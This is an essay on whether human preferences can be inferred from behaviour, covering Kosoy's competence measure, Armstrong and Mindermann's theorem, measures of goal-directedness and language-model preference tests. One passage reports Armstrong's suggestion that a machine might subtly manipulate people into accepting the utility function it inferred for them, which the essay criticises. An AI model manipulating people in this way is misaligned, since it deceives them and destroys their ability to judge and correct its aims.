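Suppose one random policy in 2^500 does as well as a certain person at the goal of staying fit, and one in 2^530 does as well as that person at the goal of staying fit except when tired. Adding the exception makes the goal match the person's behaviour better by 30 bits. Resting when tired then counts as a preference if the exception takes 20 bits to describe, but as a mistake if it takes 40.

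Mistakes with no pattern take many bits to describe as preferences, so the measure will usually treat them as mistakes. Mistakes that follow a simple rule are harder to distinguish from preferences. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong asks what allows us to call anchoring a bias instead of an odd reward function. Anchoring is the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a judgement, as when someone bids more for a bottle of wine after seeing a large number on a raffle ticket. A preference for paying more after seeing large numbers takes very few bits to describe. But adding it may not improve the fit by much, because simple rules are also common among random policies. Whether the measure treats anchoring as a bias or a preference could therefore depend on a few bits and the choice of programming language.

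### Goals that take work to achieve

Measuring simplicity by description length alone has a more basic problem. A short program could try every policy and pick the best one for U. It would be only a fixed number of bits, c, longer than the description of U and the world. If the world is simple to describe, a simplicity prior makes that program's policy fairly likely, and that policy does at least as well on U as any person's. So g(π | U) is at most about K(U) + c, and no goal can score much more than c, however competent the person is.

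The exact version of this argument doesn't apply to Kosoy's full definition, because the definition covers every computable world at once and no program can find the best policy for all of them. But a commenter pointed out that a short program with an enormous running time might come close, so a policy could pursue a goal very effectively and still get a low score. Kosoy replied that she knew this and expected the version with unlimited computing to be only a toy model. A more realistic version would also penalize computing time.

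Counting running time penalises the exhaustive search. A program can check for checkmate almost instantly, but finding the moves that lead to it against a strong opponent takes a lot of computation, so a grandmaster's games are excellent evidence of wanting to win. The goal of doing exactly what the grandmaster does still scores about 0, because checking whether a move fits that goal means running the grandmaster's policy.

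By this standard, an observer can learn little about what the person on the sofa wants. Lying down takes no skill and going for a run takes very little planning, so a simple policy can do either as well as the person does. Competence is evidence of a person's goals when those goals are hard to achieve, but the two friends disagree about something easy.

### What competence leaves undetermined

Kosoy conjectured that for an ideally competent agent, any two utility functions that explain the behaviour must be almost the same, apart from their scale and zero point. A commenter objected that a Go player's best moves might not change if one weird, avoidable position were worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated. Suppose an honest person never steals, and an observer changes that person's utility function so that everything after a theft is worth 0. If honesty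 was the better choice and still is, the person will behave as before. Kosoy suggested that a weaker version of the conjecture might hold.

When the observer also has to infer beliefs, some ambiguity remains however competent the person is. Kosoy notes that the beliefs and the utility function can be changed together in certain ways that leave the decision problem the same, and she proposes recovering only the product of the two. That product would not be enough to tell the ambitious pessimist from the anxious optimist.

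Kosoy wants to use the inferred goal for what she calls *superimitation*, in which a machine takes someone's policy and pursues the same goal significantly better. She acknowledges a dilemma. The machine can presumably infer the goal almost perfectly only if the person is almost perfectly competent, which leaves nothing to improve. If the person is less competent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of better planning. She proposes giving the machine an advantage, such as more options, more information or faster computing. This would let it achieve more, but wouldn't make the inferred goal more accurate.

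She suspects that ambiguity left by imperfect rationality can be resolved arbitrarily, or perhaps cautiously. An arbitrary choice is fine if the remaining goals all lead to much the same actions. Suppose the two friends' accounts are the only goals left for the person on the sofa. Both favour running at weekends, so the machine can safely help with that. The friends disagree only about weekday evenings, when an arbitrary choice could lose everything at stake. A cautious machine could toss a coin, but that wouldn't help resolve the disagreement.

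### Whether values have to be recoverable

Kosoy also has a philosophical reason to expect some method of this kind to work. In her online discussion with Christiano, she argued that if we couldn't infer people's values from their behaviour, values would have to exist somewhere outside the physical universe. That doesn't follow, because values could depend entirely on physical facts without depending only on behaviour. Two people with the same policy might have different mental processes. Kosoy has since broadened what counts as a policy to include some of the computations a person carries out. This makes her position more plausible, but a policy then includes more than behaviour in the ordinary sense.

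Even if behaviour does determine values, someone still has to find the rule that connects them. Kosoy expected sensible definitions of the inferred goal to agree, much as all sensible choices of programming language lead to similar predictions in the general theory of prediction based on simplicity priors. But unlike a poor starting point for prediction, a poor definition of someone's goal can't be corrected by new observations, even those of a perfect predictor.

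Kosoy has a better reply to the objection that humans have no utility function at all. She argues that anyone who asks whether a machine is good or safe already assumes that people have reasonably well-defined values. The sun's centre of mass isn't perfectly well defined either, she points out, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers use it without trouble. This is a good reason to treat people as having goals when designing a machine, but it doesn't show that those goals are the ones their behaviour serves best.

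### Committees that haven't agreed

Christiano's example of a committee without a good compromise is a problem for this approach, but Kosoy had an answer for committees that cooperate well. If no alternative to the committee's choice would make one member better off without making another worse off, the committee acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. An observer could then infer that sum.

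| Use of the land | Value to the first councillor | Value to the second councillor |
|---|---|---|
| Large park | 10 | 2 |
| Large library | 2 | 10 |
| Small park and small library | 7 | 7 |
| Leave it empty | 0 | 0 |

If the councillors build the small park and library, an observer can infer that the committee gives each of them between 37.5% and 62.5% of the weight. But if they argue for years and the land stays empty, no weighting explains the outcome, because empty land is worth nothing to either of them. The goal their behaviour serves best may be keeping the land empty, which neither of them wants.

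Christiano agreed that, under suitable conditions, rational agents will eventually behave as if they were maximising something. He objected that Kosoy's argument assumed they already did, whereas real committees usually don't. Kosoy replied by modelling the failure as a lack of time to think, as in her homeopathy example. That may work when the members would agree after more thought, but it is less convincing when they have thought for years and each is holding out for more.

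The objection matters for individuals too. Kosoy accepts that a person might consist of several agents, or have preferences that change over time, but hopes the parts will often cooperate well enough to behave like one agent. The parts of the naive gym member in Skalse and Abate's example don't cooperate that well, and the member's behaviour serves the goal of paying for a gym and not using it.

Kosoy also suggested a practical method: train a program to infer the goals of artificial agents whose utility functions the designers had chosen at random, then apply it to a human. Christiano thought this relied on strong assumptions about how well the training would carry over. Shah and colleagues' simulations give some reason for hope, since a planner learned from grids with known rewards worked well on other grids. But those grids all involved the same kind of simulated person. If the artificial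 agents never procrastinate, the program has no way to learn that people sometimes do.

### Agents, devices and mice

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, instead use competence to judge whether a system has goals at all. They compare two ways of explaining its behaviour. Explaining it as a *device* means listing what it does in response to each input, while explaining it as an *agent* means giving a goal and assuming that it usually takes the best action. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a curve. A network that plays Go is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its millions of settings. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

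Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. The triangle was either heading for one of the balloons or following one of about 10^14 possible tables of reactions to whatever was in front of it. They also allowed an agent to change its goal occasionally. Under that assumption, the person on the sofa might have one goal from Monday to Friday and another at weekends.

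The constant that limits Kosoy's method also limits this one. Under a simplicity prior, the description of an agent as a device is never much longer than its description as an agent, because a fixed program can turn any goal into behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs to weaken this effect.

They also treat every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If there are two actions to choose from, and the system takes the better one k times out of T, the probability of its behaviour under a given goal is

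1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k occasions out of T. Over a week, the person on the sofa runs twice and rests five times. C(7, 2) and C(7, 5) are both 21, so wanting to run every day and wanting to rest every day each give a probability of 1/168. Wanting exactly what they do gives 1/8, and so does wanting the opposite. On the triangle's grid there were four directions and so usually several ways to go wrong, which made constant failure less probable than constant success. With only two actions, an observer who wants to tell a goal from its reverse has to assume that people get things right more than half the time.

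*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. The measure uses whichever Boltzmann planner predicts best, at any level of competence. If a mouse in a corridor goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

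A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether a result is an accident, and a mouse that avoids the cheese every time isn't doing so by accident. They note that anyone who disagrees can give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance. Their measure doesn't penalise complexity, so if any goal is allowed, someone who always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what they do. In practice, researchers limit the goals by choosing what the goals may depend on, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

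### Competent at what

To assume that people are competent, we have to decide which situations to count and how much weight to give each one. In the toy case, with one weekday evening and one weekend morning, the person was equally good at running and at resting. If we count all seven days of the week, and treat all 128 ways of running and resting as equally likely, 120 of them include at least as much running as the person does, but only 29 include at least as much rest. By Kosoy's formula, running now gets 0.09 bits and resting gets 2.1, although the person and the goals are the same. The problem is worse for a full policy, which also covers casinos, misleading advertisements and forced surgery, because nothing in the policy shows how much those situations should count.

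Even if we assume that people are competent, it is also hard to distinguish what they want from what they need to get it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if someone's decisions can affect one thing only through another, their behaviour looks at least as directed at the second thing as at the first. For example, a person who saves for a comfortable retirement, and can affect it only through their bank balance, will appear to care about the balance at least as much as the retirement. A machine that took the balance to be their goal might keep them saving for the rest of their life.

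Measuring competence without first choosing a goal has a similar problem. The blog post *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* proposes defining intelligence as a tendency to get things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as energy, and then looking for differences between equally intelligent agents that might count as their goals. But it acknowledges that some goals make an agent look less intelligent, as when an impatient agent doesn't build up resources. By the same reasoning, someone who turns down a promotion to spend more time in the garden would look less competent than a colleague who accepts it, and an observer who assumed competence might wrongly conclude that the gardener had made a mistake.

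*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, partly because goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player might want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. A mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A perfect predictor can answer many of the questions the paper raises, such as whether the mouse would run after a different piece. But if the tennis player eases off once the match looks safe, they may not care about the margin, or they may have become careless, and both explanations fit everything the player would ever do.

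*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate ability from effort by comparing how well a model does on a task with how well it could have done by making full use of its abilities. A model that makes full use of them scores 1, even if it fails the task, and random performance scores 0. In one task, a model that measures blocks badly won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1. This would be a sensible way to study the person on the sofa if the friends could agree on what the person is able to do. If tiredness limits the person's ability to run, resting on Tuesday is compatible with wanting to run, but if it only makes running less pleasant, resting shows a lack of interest.

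Beliefs cause a similar difficulty. An American who looks the wrong way before crossing a British road is doing what works at home. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore supports judging behaviour by what an agent believes as well as by the facts. But this makes failure easier to excuse, because almost any behaviour looks competent given strange enough beliefs.

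*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) makes the dependence explicit by defining a system as an "as-if agent" only with respect to a particular theory of rationality and particular assumptions about how the system thinks. Kosoy's measure has the advantage of being less flexible, because it applies one general rule to everyone and doesn't need a list of human biases. But the rule that people want whatever they are best at getting, after a penalty for complexity, is still a normative assumption.

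The rule is most doubtful where people are very good at getting something they wish they didn't want. A daily smoker who hopes to quit will find an open shop at midnight, keep a lighter working in the rain and remember a spare packet for a long journey, but their attempts to quit may be half-hearted and badly planned. If we judge by competence, the smoker wants to smoke. Many people would still say that the smoker really wants to stop, based mainly on what the smoker says.

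## Using people's own judgements about their mistakes

When a smoker says they want to stop, most listeners would treat that as better evidence of what the smoker wants than their lighter and spare packet of cigarettes. People often comment on their own behaviour ("I should have gone running", "I wasn't thinking"), and they largely agree about one another's errors. A machine might therefore be able to find out what people want by listening to them.

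### Why speech doesn't refute the theorem

The theorem already covers speech, because everything a person would say is part of their policy. A compatible pair must produce what the person says, but what they say need not be true. The person on the sofa may say "I wish I had gone running" because they wish it, or to be friendly to someone who has just come back from a run. Either explanation can predict everything they will ever say about running.

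Armstrong worked through a small case in a 2017 blog post about regret, *Normative assumptions*. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, then says whether they are happy with the gift. They say they are happy after getting the sword and unhappy after getting the iPhone. Four numbers describe their rewards:

- α is how much more they value the sword than the iPhone.
- β is how much they value saying "happy" instead of "unhappy", whatever the gift.
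- γ is the extra value of saying "happy" after getting the sword.
- δ is the extra value of saying "happy" after getting the iPhone.

If the person is rational, their words imply that β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0. If they always do what is worst for them, both inequalities reverse. But an observer choosing the next gift needs to know α, which appears in neither pair of inequalities, so the person could still hate swords and enjoy saying the opposite.

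If the observer assumes that expressions of regret are sincere, α can't be negative. That assumption is normative, and it still doesn't show that the person is rational, because they may want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail every time they try.

Armstrong's remedy is to let the person act to improve their chance of getting the sword. If they say they want it and also try to get it, they are acting rationally at least in that respect. They could still be a hopeless liar, but then the planner would have to be rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech, which takes longer to describe. A simplicity prior therefore becomes useful once the observer assumes that some statements are sincere.

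### Deciding which statements to believe

People aren't always sincere. Someone opening a present in front of the relative who chose it will say they love it even if they don't. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a person who regrets every choice they make, so nobody could infer their preferences from their regret. Rewarding a machine for reducing regret is also dangerous, because the machine might stop the person on the sofa from complaining by making sure they never see anyone running.

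If designers ask people which statements to believe, they get more statements, which may also be untrue. Armstrong makes this point in a second post, also called *Normative assumptions*, about answers, emotions and narratives. If we doubt someone who says "I am not racist", their adding that they were telling the truth does little to reassure us. If other people label the statements, the machine learns from those people's biases, so the designers still have to trust someone at some point.

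We rely on such judgements in everyday life without noticing, and the programmer who fixed a clickbait filter relied on them too. In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong calls this reasonable because evolution has given people similar assumptions about one another. But he expects the approach to go wrong when the filter meets unfamiliar material or when the readers differ from the programmers.

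Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people agree about who has made a mistake, they must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. However many people agree, they aren't providing independent evidence for those assumptions. Their agreement still matters here, because the intended pair is by definition the one that matches considered human judgement. If everyone would agree, after careful thought, that the dinner guest didn't mean to spill the wine, no further test of the intended pair could show that they were wrong.

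### What makes something a mistake

In his second post, Armstrong also asks why people call anchoring a bias. He considers a buyer who offers less for a product after hearing a low random number, after being insulted by the seller, or after being insulted by the seller in an exchange that will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the lower offer a bias after the random number and perfectly rational after the public insult, with the private insult somewhere in between.

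The buyer does the same thing each time, so the difference comes from what we think should matter to people. We expect them to care about insults and reputation, but not about random numbers. Armstrong concludes that rationality is mostly a theory about what doesn't matter. He thinks we get this theory from the stories we tell about ourselves, in which we treat a few deep emotions as part of who we are and small, isolated preferences as quirks.

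Economists sometimes try to prove that a pattern of choices is irrational by showing that it loses money. Someone with circular preferences among three flats, for example, might pay a fee for each move and end up back in the first flat. A commenter replied that this would be rational for a person who enjoyed moving. We call it a mistake because we don't think people care about moving in circles, and behaviour alone can't establish whether they do.

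### The optimistic scenario

A machine might need only a little help to acquire these assumptions. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which designers label a few examples. They might tell the machine that a particular case of anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often overlook options they have never seen. The machine then generalises from these examples to form its own categories of preference, belief and bias.

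A few labels contain very little information, but they could help a machine use much more. Psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias are full of descriptions of what people want and how they go wrong. Without the labels, a machine could treat all of this as more behaviour to predict. It could conclude that everybody is perfectly rational and that psychologists write about bias only because doing so benefits them. Knowing every human being's policy wouldn't rule this out. With the labels, the machine might recognise that the papers describe the same categories as the labels and start to learn from them.

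### The pessimistic scenario

In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, the labels don't generalise, because biases and preferences are too alike. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. Suppose that a shopper's offer for a bar of chocolate, in dollars, is

offer = 5 + 0.05 × x.

If x is the last two digits of the shopper's social security number, the formula describes anchoring. If x is the percentage of cocoa in the bar, it describes a taste for dark chocolate. In both cases the offer rises from $6 to $9 as x goes from 20 to 80. A machine that looked only at the formula could not distinguish the two.

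Biases can also be very different from one another. Armstrong mentions racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control, none of which looks much like anchoring. He thinks this may be because the brain reuses its parts. Moral concern about purity, for instance, draws on disgust. If anchoring has more in common with taste than with hindsight bias, a machine that has learned about anchoring may misclassify both taste and hindsight bias.

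Designers could correct each error with another label, but the machine might fail again as soon as it reached a new area. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help an image-recognition system trained on wrongly labelled images. More reading might not help either. Armstrong quotes a saying, attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a war fought by a united people as war is worse than peace. To learn anything about human preferences from that, a reader has to consider whether the quotation is genuine, what its author had lived through, and how war has changed since, which already takes a good understanding of people.

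The machine could try to copy the faculty that people use to understand one another. But that faculty is also part of the brain, and the machine would need some way to distinguish it from the rest of it.

### Comparing actions with approval

Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested a way to use fewer labels. People often disapprove of what they do. If the same preferences lie behind both their actions and their approval, any difference between the two must come from bias. For example, people seem to be more impatient when they act than when they say what they would prefer.

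Suppose we could measure how strongly the person on the sofa leans towards running on a weekday evening, with positive scores for running and negative scores for resting. The score is −2 based on their actions and +1 based on what they approve of. Each score is their real preference plus whatever bias affects that measurement.

| Explanation | Real preference for running | Bias in acting | Bias in approving |
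|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness distorts what they do | +1 | −3 | 0 |
| Guilt distorts what they approve of | −2 | 0 | +3 |
| Both happen | 0 | −2 | +1 |

The comparison shows that the two biases differ by 3, but not how to divide the 3 between them. The two friends hold the views in the first two rows. Martin accepts that designers would still need labels and explicit information about what counts as a bias, and hopes only that they would need less. That seems right, since the comparison can at least show designers where to look. It reveals a conflict on weekday evenings and none at weekends.

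Some designers already give more weight to what people approve of than to what they do. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults arranged news feeds for imagined people according to those people's stated values. The researchers concluded that ranking by stated preferences could usefully complement ranking by clicks and other engagement. Participants thought platforms kept using engagement because it suited the companies' business, not because it reflected what users valued. But someone who says they want serious news and reads celebrity gossip could be giving in to temptation, or could have said it only to sound respectable.

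Approval also depends on when somebody asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines "reflective endorsement" as how far a person still supports what happened when they look back on it at a chosen time, T. Someone has to choose T, and the person on the sofa might disapprove of Tuesday's rest on Wednesday morning, approve of it at the end of an exhausting month, and disapprove again at seventy.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, measured such changes with a browser extension that prompted eight people to rate their conversations with AI systems immediately, and again after a related event such as an email confirming a booking. Over two weeks, the extension recorded 182 conversations, 71 of them with a second rating. Trust changed between the two ratings (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, and participants said this was because they had checked the answers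 or looked at their options again.

This is weak evidence, because there were only eight participants and the extension asked about six qualities. Six independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 24% of the time. The change is also easy to interpret, because someone who trusts an answer less after finding an error in it has learned a fact, and almost everyone would prefer the later judgement. The person on the sofa may have learned nothing new when they change their mind about Tuesday, so that change is harder to interpret.

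### How steady people's judgements are

Armstrong and Mindermann list several reasons to doubt that people have a fixed view of their own values and mistakes. A 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, which she attributed to different cultural ideas of what a person is.

People in the same culture disagree too. In the *Allais paradox*, a standard problem in decision theory, people make two choices:

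- $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second. Let u(1) and u(5) be the values of $1 million and $5 million, where winning nothing has value 0. Preferring the certain million means that u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), or 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5). Preferring the 10% chance means the opposite, that 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1). According to expected utility theory, anyone who makes both choices has therefore made a mistake.

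Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which answers were rational. Some participants changed their minds after the researchers argued for one side. A machine that asked these participants whether they had made a mistake would have received different answers before and after the argument.

In a 1983 survey study cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, even the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. If a machine asked the person on the sofa about their heart health before asking about Tuesday evening, they might express more regret than if it had first asked about their working day. People also tend to overlook their own biases, which makes their judgements unreliable in the cases where they would be most useful.

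None of this shows that all such judgements are unreliable. Hardly anyone would say that they want to pay more for chocolate because of their social security number, whatever order the questions came in.

### Armstrong's plan for combining preferences

In 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda for turning this kind of material into a single utility function. He thought the approach had at least a 10% chance of working and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other methods.

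The agenda starts with *partial preferences*, which compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. Armstrong says these preferences exist in people's mental models, so what people say is only evidence of them. To find more, the machine predicts how a person would respond to short hypothetical questions. The questions have to be short because a long conversation could create new preferences. Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it, and preferences about very unfamiliar situations get less weight.

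The machine then groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations and adds them up. People also have *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their preferences, such as wanting to be more generous. These raise or lower the weights of their other preferences.

Suppose the person on the sofa gives comfort after work a weight of 3 and fitness a weight of 2, so the total favours resting by 1. But they would also like to care more about their health. If this meta-preference doubles the weight of fitness to 4, the total favours running by 1. If it raises the weight only to 2.5, the total still favours resting, by 0.5. The person's statements don't determine how much influence a meta-preference should have, so the designers have to choose a rule, although they can let the person's other preferences adjust it.

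Armstrong accepts that the method involves many choices like this. In *Reward learning summary*, he had already said that resolving such conflicts is closer to defining our values than to discovering them. He hopes that most reasonable choices will at least avoid disaster, because the method also counts strong and general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die. The method should also correct for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the machine should pursue happiness and respect for them and steer them away from the relationship. The method won't correct for bad values, so the utility function it produces for a bigot will be bigoted.

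*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple invented agent with contradictory preferences. The procedure is harder to apply to real people. One commenter on the agenda valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to extend this preference to every possible physical system, since nobody knows which systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this.

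Armstrong also expected that people who heard a machine announce their true preferences would almost inevitably say no, but that they might accept the result more readily if they helped to construct it. He even suggested that, if the result seemed safe enough, designers might want the machine to subtly manipulate people towards accepting it. A commenter objected that people who discovered this would trust the machine less and rebel more. The objection is strong, and a machine that changed people's answers would also destroy the evidence it was supposed to rely on.

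### Whether language models have solved the problem

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human talk about motives, so they are the closest thing so far to a test of the optimistic scenario. In his 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that they had already made a great deal of progress on specifying human values for a machine, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long warned would be hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had illustrated the difficulty with the example of someone who wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building. The person also wants her alive and unhurt, but doesn't include that in the wish.

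Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, understood requests like this as people meant them. It could also distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an average person, and its answers were in words anyone could read and check. He argued that designers could soon use such a model as an adequate "human value function". His claim was that MIRI should now consider human values easier to specify than it had thought, not that GPT-4 cared about them.

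Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected an advanced AI to have trouble predicting human judgements. He thought the hard part was making it want what those judgements recommend. Others asked how anyone could know that a model was only predicting human preferences and didn't have them. A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that a machine can understand honesty without being motivated by it. But it argues that such concepts are more likely to shape the motives of current models because these models learn them early in their development.

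That dispute is mostly about what a machine will do with its knowledge, but an exchange in the comments is closer to the question of what people want. One participant summarised Barnett's view as the claim that a very short program can now point to human values by calling GPT and asking it what is good. Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a very short program. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the situation, while a model built into the system could follow every step.

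They are right about the convenience, and the short program seems to remove much of the work Armstrong thought designers might have to do by hand. But both programs rely on the judgement of whoever answers. Barnett's standard was the judgement of an average person, and the two friends are average people. A model that met this standard could be used to explain why the dinner guest didn't want to spill the wine, but its answer about the sofa would have no special authority.

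### Testing models on goals and mistakes

Language models still have difficulty working out goals from behaviour, though they have improved considerably since GPT-4. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested whether models could identify the preferences behind demonstrations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, correctly identified about 63% of preferences between single options and 52% of preferences about sequences of actions.

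Models do better when researchers supply the method of inference. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combined language models with a procedure that uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from actions to preferences. With GPT-4o, the results correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal version of the same reasoning. When the researchers asked the models directly, with or without telling them to think step by step, the answers did not correlate significantly with the ideal. But the ideal version contains assumptions about how preferences lead to actions, and the high correlation shows only that the model could apply the assumptions the researchers had chosen, not that they were correct.

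Other tests don't allow for the possibility that people's choices are mistakes. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) examines whether a model can learn someone's preferences from their choices and then make good recommendations. It treats choices as revealing preferences, as standard economics does. A model could score perfectly on this test and still recommend cigarettes to a smoker who wants to quit.

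A model can also ask questions. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) notes that language models usually answer a request immediately, even when they need more information. The researchers gave four models planning problems from five standard domains, in which the user's stated goal differed from the real one because the user misunderstood the situation. They compared how well each model identified the real goal before and after asking questions. Asking is useful for a model that doesn't know the person's policy, but a perfect predictor would gain nothing from it because it already knows the answers.

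Language models' estimates of what people want are not always consistent. Some systems ask a language model how much a person would pay for various things and then calculate a utility function from its answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether any single utility function could reproduce such answers. If a model's estimates are that someone would pay $8 for a mug and $5 for a pen, its estimate for swapping the pen for the mug should be $3. Ford and colleagues found that the models' answers were too inconsistent for one utility function to summarise faithfully. People's own valuations are inconsistent too, as the experiments with coffee mugs showed, so a model's inconsistent answers might describe people accurately. But a designer who needs one utility function would still have to decide which answers to change.

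Models also choose goals differently from people. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models, including GPT-5 and Centaur, choose which goals to pursue. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model varied little. This is evidence against using a model's own choices as a substitute for a person's. It doesn't show that the models misunderstand people, because choosing a goal is a different task from judging someone else's.

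### What a model takes from its training text

Suppose a designer asks a language model whether the person on the sofa made a mistake on Tuesday, and acts on the answer. The model has learned from millions of novels, advice columns and arguments what people tend to write about cases like this. By acting on its answer, the designer assumes that the writers were mostly sincere and mostly distinguished preferences from mistakes correctly. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, the labels were supposed to supply this assumption, but here it comes from the text the model learned from.

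The assumption is probably safe for anchoring and spilt wine, but for the sofa it may favour one of the friends. People who regret missing a run have a reason to write about it, while those who enjoyed an evening on the sofa seldom mention it. A model could therefore learn that resting after work is usually a mistake. Miller's results suggest that what the model learns could also depend on which cultures supplied most of the text.

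Developers then add further judgements through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that raters make mistakes and have their own biases. It proposes changing how rational the training method assumes raters to be when a bias is likely. This approach assumes, as the researchers openly state, that people hold true preferences that their ratings may obscure. It also requires some way to tell when a bias is likely, so the problem of separating preferences from mistakes recurs in training the model that was supposed to solve it.

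Language models can learn people's biases as well as what people say about them. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) gave language models questions that psychologists designed to reveal human biases. On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers, which were also less rational by the standard of expected utility. Claude 3 Opus matched the typical human response on four of six questions. On questions about beliefs, Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right. Both models date from 2024. A model that shares a bias may still be able to identify it in others, as psychologists do, but it would be risky to treat the model's own choices as a standard of what people would want without their mistakes.

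If a model could state the rule it uses to tell a mistake from a preference, people could decide whether to accept that rule. But *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several studies in which the values that models stated differed from the ones they acted on. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the general principles that models endorsed with their choices in specific situations, and found that changes in context often led them to depart from their principles. The comparison left out Claude, which gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, so the researchers couldn't reliably identify its principles. A model might say that it never counts rest as a mistake and then advise the person on the sofa to get up. Anyone deciding which to believe would have the same problem with the model that the two friends have with the person.

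## Whether looking inside the person settles it

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is only about behaviour, so a machine might still learn what someone wants by examining their brain. Two people with the same policy can choose the same actions by different steps, as two pupils can get the same answers in arithmetic by different methods. The first friend could be right about one of these people and the second friend about the other.

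### Alice's hand of poker

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. The five shared cards are the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds two more kings, so her best hand is three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. If his cards were random, the chance of that would be 1 in 990, but he has been playing very confidently.

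Alice can fold, which gives Bob the money on the table, or call, which adds more money and lets the better hand win it all. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and thinks she has the better hand. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him with a big win, and thinks from his confidence that he has the tens.

| | Alice judges by the cards and expects to win | Alice judges by Bob's confidence and expects to lose |
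|---|---|---|
| She wants money | Calls | Folds |
| She wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

*Poker example*, an earlier blog post that credits the idea to Xavier O'Rourke, explains why more observation might not help. People have strong reasons to lie about both attraction and poker strategy, so Alice's answers are weak evidence. Even if she played hard for money earlier in the evening, she may have done so that Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent.

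Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that we can read the program Alice is running. They give two possibilities:

- The *card program* calculates a number, P_win, from Alice's cards and the shared cards. It calls if P_win is above 0.5.
- The *Bob program* calculates P_win from Bob's behaviour. It calls if P_win is below 0.5.

Both programs call in this hand, but Alice seems to want money if she runs the card program and seems to want to lose if she runs the Bob program.

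A perfect predictor could tell these two programs apart without looking inside, because when Alice has poor cards, the card program folds, while the Bob program still calls if Bob looks confident. We can make a case that behaviour can't settle by deleting the names from the card program. This leaves a number x that rises with the strength of Alice's cards, and a rule to call when x is above 0.5. If x is her estimate of her own chance of winning, she wants money. If x is her estimate of Bob's chance, she wants him to win and wrongly thinks strong cards lose. Both readings fit everything she would ever do and every step of her program.

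Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that reading the program works only if a variable named "P_win" means what its name suggests. A brain has no written variable names to guide such a reading.

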